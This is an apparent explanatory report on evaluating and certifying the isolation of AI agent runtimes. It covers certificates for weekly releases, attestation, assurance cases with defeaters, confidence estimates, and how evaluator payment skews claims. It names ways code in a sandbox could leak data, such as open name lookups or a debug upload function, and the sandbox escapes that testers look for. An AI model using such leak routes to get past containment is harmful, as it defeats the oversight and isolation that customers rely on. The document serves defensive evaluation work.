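Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 findings from the firm's 12-week audit, eight of them high severity. Meta fully resolved 16 before launch and partly addressed four, leaving eight of low or informational severity. The auditors think many of the problems would have come up in negative testing, in which testers deliberately make a component misbehave or send it malicious input. An evaluator of an agent runtime can test the attestation check this way, by presenting an old attestation, a wrong measurement or an outdated patch level and confirming that the client refuses to connect.

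### Certificates and weekly releases

All these reviews describe a service at one point in time, and a slow evaluation can be out of date before it ends. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to evaluate version 4.2, while the developer releases a new version every week. The certified version is 52 releases behind when the certificate appears. If the laboratory immediately starts on the latest version, version 4.2 will be 104 releases behind by the time the next certificate arrives. Customers who insisted on certified software would always be running code that is one to two years old and lacks the security fixes made since, while those who installed every update would never be running the certified version.

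Common Criteria schemes have a procedure for updates called assurance continuity. The developer submits an analysis of the changes and their effect on the evidence. If the effect on assurance is minor, the scheme can extend the certificate to the new version without another evaluation. If it is major, evaluators must examine the product again, but they can reuse earlier results. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, since changing one line in the network filter's `check_destination` would probably be major.

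An update can make a security review out of date, as happened with Google's service. The 2025 reviewers listed, among its main protections, that servers never stored user data on a physical medium and kept it in memory only as briefly as possible. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer. This layer may be well protected, but the 2025 review can't establish that, because it covered a system designed not to retain user data.

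New hardware can have a similar effect, since attestation relies on the manufacturer as well as the software. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Apple's new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia processors. An evaluator who had examined only Apple's hardware would need to examine the new processors and their signing keys, even if Apple's promise to users stayed the same.

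One remedy is to certify a small core that seldom changes. For version 4.2, the core would be the components that enforce isolation, such as the filter and the resolver. If only four of the year's 52 releases changed the core, the laboratory would have four changes to examine. The attestation would need a separate measurement of the core, because a measurement of the whole runtime would change every week and customers could not tell whether the certified part had changed. Someone would still have to check each release for new features that bypass the filter.

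Another remedy is to certify the release process. Apple commissions audits of its controls for setting up and verifying Private Cloud Compute servers. Each report covers 12 months, and Apple issues a new one every quarter, so the evidence stays fairly recent however often the software changes. But the auditor expresses no opinion on Apple's AI services. Sentry's researcher found the flaw in the program that sets up the servers, and auditing the controls around that work doesn't involve searching the program for bugs. Following a good release process also doesn't prevent bad decisions. AWS may have followed its procedures perfectly when it withdrew its first fix for the open name lookups.

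The third option is to retest every release automatically. The probes planned for version 4.2 take six hours, so they could easily be run on each weekly release, whereas a quarterly retest would cover only about one release in 13. The probes would catch a setting that an update had reset, but rarely a new kind of attack.

The remedies work best together, because each covers something the others miss. A client could accept a weekly release if its core had the certified measurement, the public log contained a signed set of passing test results for that exact release, and nobody had revoked it. If any condition failed, the client would refuse to send data. This would let most updates through without delay and give the developer a reason to keep the core small. If AWS had attested its resolver and logged each version, customers of its Sandbox mode could also have seen in November 2025 that the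 secure version was no longer running.

### Certificates for agent versions and actions

Two proposals from 2026 use similar cryptography to certify agents or their actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) would require a separate certificate for each important action, such as changing a firewall rule. The agent can only propose the action. A trusted service checks the proposal against evidence and policy, then signs a certificate that applies to that action, for a limited time and under one identity. A separate program, the broker, has the authority to carry out the action. Just before doing so, it checks that the certificate is still valid and that the system has not changed too much since approval.

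He and Yu built a prototype and ran 2,500 attempts through it, using 500 labelled actions. Their security argument assumes that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker. That assumption is itself an isolation claim, which somebody would have to evaluate by the usual methods. Generated code is a blind spot, as it is for other checks at the tool call.

Their method of revocation would be useful for runtimes, though. Every certificate carries the number of the revocation period in which it was issued. The operator can start a new period at any time, and the broker then rejects all certificates from earlier periods. If a certification body did the same, it could cancel the affected certificates when a new escape was discovered, and clients would stop sending data the next time they checked. Customers would not have to notice an announcement and work out whether it applied to them.

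*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties a version of an agent to its behavioural test results and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. A machine can check the certificate before it allows the agent into use. This prevents a company from testing one version and deploying another, but the certificate's value still depends on the quality of the tests. In a pilot, the paper's method of generating tests covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative. A signature can protect those results from alteration, but most of the requirements would still be untested.

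A version number may not be specific enough either. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches on a sanctions list because a rule for converting names was misconfigured. A certificate that covered only the agent's version could have remained valid after someone introduced that error. The certificate should include a hash of the configuration and identify the language model. Neither the behavioural tests nor He and Yu's approvals show what code in the sandbox can access, so a buyer would also need a certificate for the runtime.

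Certificates that pass between companies also need a shared way to identify agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. For now, these certificates are easiest to use within a single organisation, which can assign its own identifiers and control the machines that check them.

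## Arguing from the evidence to the claim with an assurance case

By now an evaluator of version 4.2 could have a security target, a traceability table, a proof about the network filter, a log of 21,600 probes and an attestation from the servers. Each supports part of the storage-only claim, but someone still has to show that together they support all of it. An assurance case is a written argument that does this. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reader can inspect.

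Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where people usually call them safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists standards that recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

### The parts of a case

| Part | What it is | Storage-only example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system that is either true or false | Code in the sandbox cannot send name lookups to outside servers |
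| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means and where it applies | Version 4.2, storage-only mode, default settings |
| Argument | The reason why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough | Lookups can leave only through the resolver, which forwards none |
| Evidence | Known facts on which the smallest claims rest | An outside server's record during a lookup probe |
| Assumption | A statement that the case relies on without arguing for it | The processor keeps virtual machines apart |
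| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument or some evidence | The probe may have been broken |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a lookup arriving at BeyondTrust's server. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the evaluator tested only web connections, the claim about lookups could still be true, but the test gives no reason to believe it.

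Authors often draw a case as a diagram. The most common notation is probably Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims are "goals" in rectangles, arguments are "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. The 2021 version added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything that a challenge has defeated.

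Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. Its main practical difference from GSN is that it normally puts an argument between a claim and the smaller claims that support it, so a missing reason is easier to notice. In GSN, an author may leave out the strategy and connect the claims directly. An indented outline can hold the same content as either diagram, and developers can store it next to the code.

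SCSC points out that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. The earlier edition of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an international standard for assurance cases, required certain contents and structure but explicitly set no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a developer could have complied with a bad case.

### The argument missing from DO-178C

DO-178C lists objectives that aircraft software developers must meet but does not state the argument that meeting them makes the software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed that argument at NASA. They kept to the standard's wording and guessed as little as possible, to avoid writing the case they would have preferred.

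At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two supporting claims are that the software's high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of what the wider system needs from it, and that the executable program satisfies those requirements. Together they show that the software is correct. Concluding that it is also safe requires assuming that a separate safety process has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements.

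At the next level down, a Level D developer shows that the high-level requirements are satisfactory by showing that they comply with the system's requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system. Neither DO-178C nor its companion guide explains why this is enough, so Holloway and Graydon could only write that it is, which they call a trivial argument. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to write down a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but seldom agreed on why.

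The gap makes it hard to substitute one kind of evidence for another. Without knowing what a test objective contributes to safety, nobody can say whether a machine-checked proof would contribute the same.

Holloway and Graydon also warn that DO-178C alone would not serve communities in which software developers write their own requirements. Developers of agent runtimes write their own, so they could copy the standard's traceability and testing without having the safety process that the whole argument depends on.

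The reconstruction seems faithful, since no one at the public presentations expressed strong doubts about it. But Holloway and Graydon could not judge most of the supporting arguments in the abstract, because an argument's strength depends on a project's actual documents. A buyer should therefore ask for a case about version 4.2 rather than accept a template for runtimes in general.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

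Holloway and Graydon thought that a developer could work from an argument instead of a long list of objectives, and their work contributed to a proposal to do this. A group of specialists sponsored by the FAA condensed the existing objectives into three "overarching properties". *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them. The document is not official guidance, and the properties are meant as an optional alternative to the existing objectives.

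| Property | What the developer must show | Question for the storage-only claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders need | Do the requirements rule out every other exchange of data, including name lookups? |
| Correctness | The product does what the description requires under foreseeable conditions | Does the filter block every request that the requirements forbid? |
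| Innocuity | Nothing in the product beyond the description has an unacceptable impact | Can `debug_upload` send data out? |

These questions separate failures that a long checklist can lump together. If the requirements omit lookups, intent fails even if the code is correct. A forgotten upload function is a failure of innocuity, because no requirement covers it.

Intent is the hardest of the three to show. The proposal assumes, without requiring a justification, that stakeholders know enough to express what they need. Few customers would think to ask for restricted name lookups. They know they want nothing sent anywhere except their bucket, so the developer has to work out what that implies for each route.

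Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists more than a dozen uses of the properties. In one, researchers examined a neural network that monitors battery health in an aircraft's power supply. They could show innocuity but not full intent or correctness, because the data might not have been representative. This result is more useful than a plain failure because the developer can see what is missing.

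The working group planned to publish criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. It dropped the idea after case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in criteria-based approaches, so reviewers have to assess arguments instead. Daw and Holloway think checklists work well when people already agree on the objectives and how to meet them. For new kinds of system, the applicant has to justify the objectives too. Agent runtimes are a new kind of system, which also means that two competent reviewers may reach different verdicts.

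### A case for the storage-only claim

The following outline is a short but complete case for version 4.2. The evidence and resolutions are hypothetical, and the developer, the operator and the evaluator would need to produce them.

- Top claim: In storage-only mode, code in the sandbox of version 4.2 can read and write the customer's own bucket and cannot exchange data with anything else.
  - Context: The security target defines the boundary, the default settings and the expected attacker. It excludes timing signals between programs.
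  - Assumptions: The processor keeps virtual machines apart, and the storage service enforces its own access rules.
  - Argument: The top claim holds if the design closes every other route, the code implements the design and adds no route, the settings keep the controls on, customers' machines run that code with those settings, and updates and attacks do not change any of this.
  - Claim 1, design: The design closes every route for data except the one to the customer's bucket.
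    - Evidence: A security risk assessment that lists the routes and the control that closes each one.
    - Evidence: A machine-checked proof that the filter and the resolver let nothing else through, in a model that includes all the listed routes.
    - Defeater 1: The list may omit a route, such as name lookups, and the proof would then omit it too.
      - Resolution: An outside tester who has not seen the list compiles another one by recording everything that leaves a host. Each route on the tester's list, including name lookups, is also on the developer's.
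  - Claim 2, code: The released program does what the design requires and contains no other route.
    - Evidence: A traceability table with no empty cells, and a passing test for each requirement.
    - Evidence: The evaluator's review of the source code of every component that enforces isolation.
    - Defeater 2: The function `debug_upload` sends data out, and no requirement calls for it.
      - Resolution: The developer deletes it, and the build system now rejects any untraced function in these components.
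    - Defeater 3: One AI model wrote the requirements, the code and the tests, so all of them may share a mistake.
      - Resolution: A person rewrites the requirements, and an outside tester derives new tests from them.
  - Claim 3, configuration: The runtime starts in storage-only mode and warns the user if anyone changes the mode.
    - Evidence: Probes of a fresh installation in which the evaluator changed nothing.
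    - Evidence: A test in which the evaluator switches to open mode and the warning appears.
    - Defeater 4: The runtime may ignore a misspelt setting and start without the restriction.
      - Resolution: The developer writes the missing start-up check. The evaluator misspells each setting in turn, and the runtime refuses to start.
  - Claim 4, deployment: The machines that serve customers run the evaluated code with the evaluated settings.
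    - Evidence: A reproducible build, a public log of releases, and an attestation that the customer's software checks before it sends data.
    - Defeater 5: The filter reads its approved destinations from a file that the attestation does not cover.
      - Resolution: The developer builds the list into the measured software.
    - Defeater 6: The attestation may cover the sandbox's virtual machine but not the host that runs the filter.
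      - Resolution: The operator attests the host as well, and the evaluator confirms that all traffic from the sandbox passes through the filter.
  - Claim 5, operation: The isolation continues to hold as the operator updates the service and attackers look for flaws.
    - Evidence: On every release, all 24 storage-only cells of the probe plan give the expected result, according to a recorder outside the runtime.
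    - Evidence: A penetration test report that states who the testers were, what they tried and for how long.
    - Defeater 7: A probe that finds nothing may be broken.
      - Resolution: The evaluator runs each probe where it should succeed, before and after the test.
    - Defeater 8: Other attackers may find an escape that the penetration testers missed.
      - Unresolved: The certification body accepts this as a residual doubt and prints it on the certificate. If someone finds an escape, the certification body revokes the certificate and customers' software stops sending data.

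The developer has to advertise the top claim in these words. If the website promised "complete isolation", as AWS's once did, even a flawless case for the narrower claim would not support that promise.

Each item of evidence should be labeled with the version it applies to. When a release changes the resolver, the developer can then see that Claims 1 and 2 need new evidence.

### How an author could still miss the name lookups

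An author following this outline would first have to consider name lookups at Claim 1. Claiming that the design closes "every route" raises the question of what the routes are, and Defeater 1 covers the possibility that the list is incomplete. Omitting lookups would also have been hard to defend in writing, because AWS's engineers knew that lookups were on and would have had to explain why open lookups did not count against "complete isolation".

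A careless author could still produce a complete case without that line, most simply by changing "every route" to "every identified route". SCSC's introduction to GSN has an example with the same structure, with a claim that the system eliminates all hazards, a list of the identified hazards as context, and an assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. The example only explains the symbols, and the assumption is at least visible. But GSN defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, and the assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it. If an author assumes that the list of routes is complete, the case has no evidence on its most important question.

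The author could also define "exchange data" in the context as opening a connection. The claim would then not cover lookups, and every later step would be valid.

Evidence can also mislead, for example if the author relies on a failed attempt to open a web page to claim that nothing leaves the runtime. The test result is true, but it doesn't justify that conclusion. SCSC warns that people easily challenge a piece of evidence when they should challenge how the author uses it. Reviewers should therefore spend at least as much time checking whether the evidence supports the claim as they spend checking the evidence itself.

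### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

Nancy Leveson of MIT is probably the best-known critic of the method. Her main objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that it encourages confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away the rest. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

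The standard example of an assurance case gone wrong is the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In the speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that an exposed hot pipe ignited. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

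*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. According to extracts reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. A developer whose sandbox has never had a known escape could easily make the same assumption.

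The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But the Review also states that a case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This criticizes how the case was prepared and implies that the method could have succeeded. It doesn't refute Leveson, though, because a method that works only when people apply it with unusual care may often fail in practice.

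Leveson (2014) prefers a prescribed process, arguing in *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that following one is not subject to confirmation bias because nobody has to choose what to tell the regulator. This argument is only partly convincing, because a process such as DO-178C removes that choice but somebody still has to decide the requirements. An author who believes the sandbox is sealed can omit lookups from the requirements as easily as from an assurance case.

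Others dispute the premise. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the same mailing list, reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, and says some companies present the same material for the same equipment under both regimes. Wilkinson, who reviewed Leveson's paper from the perspective of offshore oil and gas, thought one bold statement in it contradicted published data from the North Sea, but he found its reminders of the method's limitations useful. Neither reply settles much, since the first is based on personal experience and the second concerns an industry with many other safeguards.

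There is little good evidence on whether assurance cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2021), dismiss some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only write a case at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost. No controlled study appears to have compared accidents or security failures with and without assurance cases. This is a reason to keep expectations of a case modest, but not to prefer a checklist, whose benefits are about as poorly established.

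Agent runtimes would suit a small experiment on assurance cases. Researchers could plant the same flaws, such as an open lookup channel and an ignored setting, in copies of an open-source runtime. They could give one group of evaluators the raw evidence and another group the same evidence arranged as an assurance case, then count the flaws each group found in a week. This would show whether assurance cases help evaluators notice what is missing, but not whether they prevent attacks.

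### Countercases and independent challenge

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to the problem of bias with a stricter form of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which requires the smaller claims to entail the larger one as far as possible. An author who argues that a sandbox is sealed because four routes out of it are closed must also claim that these are all the routes, and support that claim.

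The author must also consider the case from three perspectives, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises. The positive perspective is the ordinary argument for the claim. In the negative perspective, analysts search for defeaters and try to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the remaining doubts, which somebody must explicitly accept before the case is complete.

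Countercases are the most promising part of this approach. In a countercase, somebody argues that code in the sandbox *can* reach another server, contrary to the storage-only claim, and gathers evidence for that. Confirmation bias then makes them more likely to find a leak. This resembles the refutation that aviation's security standards require, but it can also target an assumption or a definition, whose flaws no attack on the running system would expose.

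Which defeaters are found still depends heavily on who searches for them. Gohar and Hunter (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that the search has no standard structure, and as a first step they sorted real defeaters into seven broad categories. A similar collection for agent runtimes would be easy to start from public failures. People writing an assurance case could use it to remember to check lookups, ignored settings and withdrawn fixes, but it would not cover kinds of flaws that nobody has published yet.

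Independent reviewers have less at stake in the claim but usually know less about the system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers who must search for the argument and evidence and may mainly check the presentation. An outside reviewer of version 4.2 therefore needs the source code, a test copy and access to the engineers. If the reviewer lacks these, the developer's own staff might find more defeaters, despite their bias.

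AI systems may help with this work. Bloomfield and Rushby expect automation to help search for defeaters and construct countercases, but Daw and Holloway warn against automating arguments while people are still working out what counts as sufficient reasoning. Both positions seem right if engineers use AI mainly to look for flaws in the case. A mistaken defeater from a model wastes an hour of an engineer's time, but a persuasive, faulty argument for isolation can mislead everyone who relies on it.

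### Putting a number on confidence

Buyers and insurers would like a single figure for how much to trust a case. One simple option is the Baconian probability, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the case and x is the number resolved. The storage-only case scores 7|8. This score gives a broken probe and an undiscovered escape equal weight. Leaving out defeaters can also raise the score. An author who never thought of Defeater 1 and left out Defeater 8 would get a perfect 6|6.

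More elaborate methods calculate the probability that the top claim is true. Graydon and Holloway examined such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway changed these examples and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results. He thinks this is because the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic of the argument.

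Assurance 2.0 does not provide a passing score either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day, where one piece of evidence has an unresolved defeater (a reason to doubt it). Analysts may ignore the doubt when weighing the evidence if it is minor, but practitioners must set their own threshold for sufficient weight. For a claim that code *cannot* do something, someone other than the developer should decide which doubts are minor.

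A calculation shows why the numbers are fragile. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the sandbox has a leak, then runs a set of probes and a penetration test, and both find nothing. Each method misses an existing leak 10% of the time, and neither reports a leak that isn't there. If p is the initial probability of a leak and m is the probability that both methods miss an existing leak, the remaining probability of a leak is pm / (pm + 1 − p).

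| How the two methods' misses are related | m | Remaining probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The methods miss leaks independently | 1% | 0.25% |
| Both miss the same 5% of leaks and otherwise err independently | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Both miss exactly the same leaks | 10% | 2.4% |

In the middle row, the probes and the penetration testers work from the same list of routes, and 5% of leaks use a route that isn't on it. An evaluator who assumed the two tests were independent would underestimate the remaining risk about fivefold. In the bottom row, the penetration test adds nothing, since the probes alone would have given 2.4%.

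Nobody can measure how many leaks would use a route missing from the list, so the evaluator has to guess the figure that matters most. This makes 0.25% and 1.3% too uncertain to print on a certificate, but the calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. More tests from the same list cannot reduce the remaining probability below about 1.2%. If the penetration testers instead compile their own list, and its gaps are unrelated to those in the first, the probability falls to 0.25% without any extra tests.

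## Who evaluates, who pays and why claims are overstated

The estimates of remaining doubt in an assurance case depend on evaluators looking hard for leaks and reporting the ones they find. But an evaluator often works for the developer whose claim it is checking, and a developer can earn more from an impressive claim than from an accurate one. A buyer therefore needs to know who chose the evaluator, who paid, how much the developer let the evaluator see, and what the developer would lose if the claim were false.

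### When overstating a claim pays

Suppose a developer advertises "complete isolation" for a sandbox that still allows DNS lookups. This claim brings in an extra $2 million, but if it were exposed as false, refunds, lost customers and legal costs would total $10 million. Overstating is then profitable on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%, because the expected loss is less than $2 million.

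A false claim is exposed only if somebody tests the sandbox, finds the leak and publishes it, so a clause about publication in the evaluator's contract can matter as much as the evaluator's skill. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and 50%, the chance of exposure is 15% and the false claim is profitable. If the developer gives up its right to block publication and the chance of publication rises to 90%, the chance of exposure becomes 27% and the claim is no longer profitable.

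Cheap trial accounts and ready-made probes make testing more likely, and a decent bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to search hard for flaws. Precise wording also helps. "Limited access" is too vague to disprove, but the storage-only claim is false if even a single lookup reaches an outside server.

Bigger penalties deter only developers who can pay them. A start-up with $4 million can lose no more than that to a $10 million fine, so overstating its claims is profitable for its owners, on average, as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%, and doubling the fine wouldn't change that.

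Many false claims are probably honest mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. Incentives still matter, because they affect how hard a developer checks. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its claim is false, and a 15% chance that someone would expose a false claim, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.15 × $10 million, or $150,000. A Common Criteria evaluation can cost several times that, so on these figures it is cheaper not to commission one. The evaluation might also find the leak, and the developer would then have to fix it or give up the extra sales.

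### What a certificate tells a buyer

A buyer cannot see the developer's calculation, only whether the product has a certificate. Suppose half of 1,000 products are sound, and a test passes 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. If every developer takes the test, a pass raises the buyer's confidence that a product is sound from 50% to 60%. But certification is usually voluntary. If developers submit 40% of the sound products and 80% of the unsound ones, a pass lowers that confidence to 43%, as the second row of the table shows.

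| Who applies | Sound products certified | Unsound products certified | Chance that a certified product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| 40% of sound developers, 80% of unsound ones | 180 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 43% |

In the second case, 320 of the 580 uncertified products are sound (55%), a higher share than among the certified ones, so a buyer would do better to pick an uncertified product. The test is the same in both rows, and the difference comes from adverse selection, in which the developers with the most to hide are the keenest to apply. This could easily happen with agent runtimes. A well-known developer with a good sandbox may gain little from a certificate, while an unknown developer with a poor sandbox may need the certificate to sell anything.

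A stricter test can overcome this. With the same applicants, the certificate starts to help once the test passes fewer than 45% of unsound products. If it passed only 10% of them, a certified product would have an 82% chance of being sound. The improvement might be larger in practice, because developers with poor sandboxes have less reason to pay for a test they expect to fail.

### Trust seals on websites

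Adverse selection has happened with a real certificate. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that vouched for how the sites treated users' data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without these seals among about half a million of the most popular sites.

The comparison needed a measure of trustworthiness that did not come from the certifiers, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different e-mail address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

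| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006, so either TRUSTe had become less selective or its applicants had become worse. This comparison is weaker because it assumes each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

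TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and that every certified site had to make changes first. The point about changes is fair, since a scheme that makes applicants improve does some good even if they start from a low level. The rejection rate is less reassuring because it is hard to interpret without knowing who applied. Even if every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, a 5.4% rate among certified sites would mean that roughly 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy, nearly seven times the rate among uncertified sites.

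Part of the gap arose because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the number of e-mails a site sent. A site could follow all of the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. He was a member of SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a potential conflict of interest.

Enforcement was weak as well. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, so TRUSTe would have lost a customer each time it revoked a certificate.

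BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Its members look better, but only three of the 287 sites were bad, so the advantage could be chance. Its approach did not spread. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. A strict certifier of agent runtimes could face the same problem, because developers who release weekly will be tempted to use the quickest certifier.

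### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The trust seals show that a certifier paid by its members can end up with a poor membership, but not whether different payment would have helped. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested that directly in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator, which requires certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions.

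The existing system had many formal safeguards, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

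The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were called back-checks.
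- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the more accurate half.

The researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at a sample of the other plants to measure honesty under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, false passes were 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

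Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so it isn't possible to tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors who are paid more but not back-checked could still take side payments, and auditors who are back-checked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to be known as lenient. Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

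The system would be fairly easy to copy for routine tests of an agent runtime. Developers would pay a certification body, which would choose an accredited laboratory at random and pay it a fixed fee large enough to cover the work. A second laboratory would then repeat some of the tests.

Back-checks would be cheaper than in Gujarat, where somebody had to travel to a factory, because the probes are automatic. At one probe per second, the second laboratory can repeat all 300 trials in each of the 24 storage-only cells in two hours. Repeating only a sample of cells could miss invented results, and one open channel is enough to break the storage-only claim. If the first laboratory had invented the results for ten of the 72 cells in the probe plan, repeating 20% of the plan, or about 14 cells, would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one, but the chance would be only 19% if it had invented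 just one.

Accuracy payments are harder to copy, because no measurement shows how many undiscovered flaws a sandbox has. A certification body could plant known flaws in test copies and pay laboratories partly by how many they find. Random assignment also has drawbacks. Few laboratories may understand microVMs well, and a developer may hesitate to give its source code to a laboratory it did not choose.

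### Choosing a laboratory, and certifying one's own work

Developers who want a Common Criteria certificate normally choose and pay their laboratory, as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A developer can ask several laboratories how they would approach the evaluation and hire the one that expects the fewest difficulties, which gives laboratories that want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Developers can also have good reasons to prefer one laboratory, such as its experience with similar products, and nobody seems to have measured how often leniency decides the choice.

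Under Common Criteria, a national scheme reviews the laboratory's work, a safeguard that the trust seals lacked. But this review mostly covers what the laboratory wrote. A reviewer can spot a weak argument or a missing test, but can't easily tell from a report which attacks nobody tried. In Duflo and colleagues' back-checks, by contrast, engineers went to the factory and took the reading again.

Evidence from the credit rating industry suggests that payment affects judgement even among large, closely watched firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

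In aviation, the FAA authorises employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf, and it relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work on the 737 MAX. These employees know the aircraft far better than any outsider, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and controls much of what the regulator hears. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the two fatal crashes. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

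In the deception Boeing admitted, the FAA had incomplete information about the software. Boeing did not pay the FAA for a favourable answer, and changing who pays would not fix this problem. An entirely independent evaluator of an agent runtime can be misled in the same way if the developer decides what to show.

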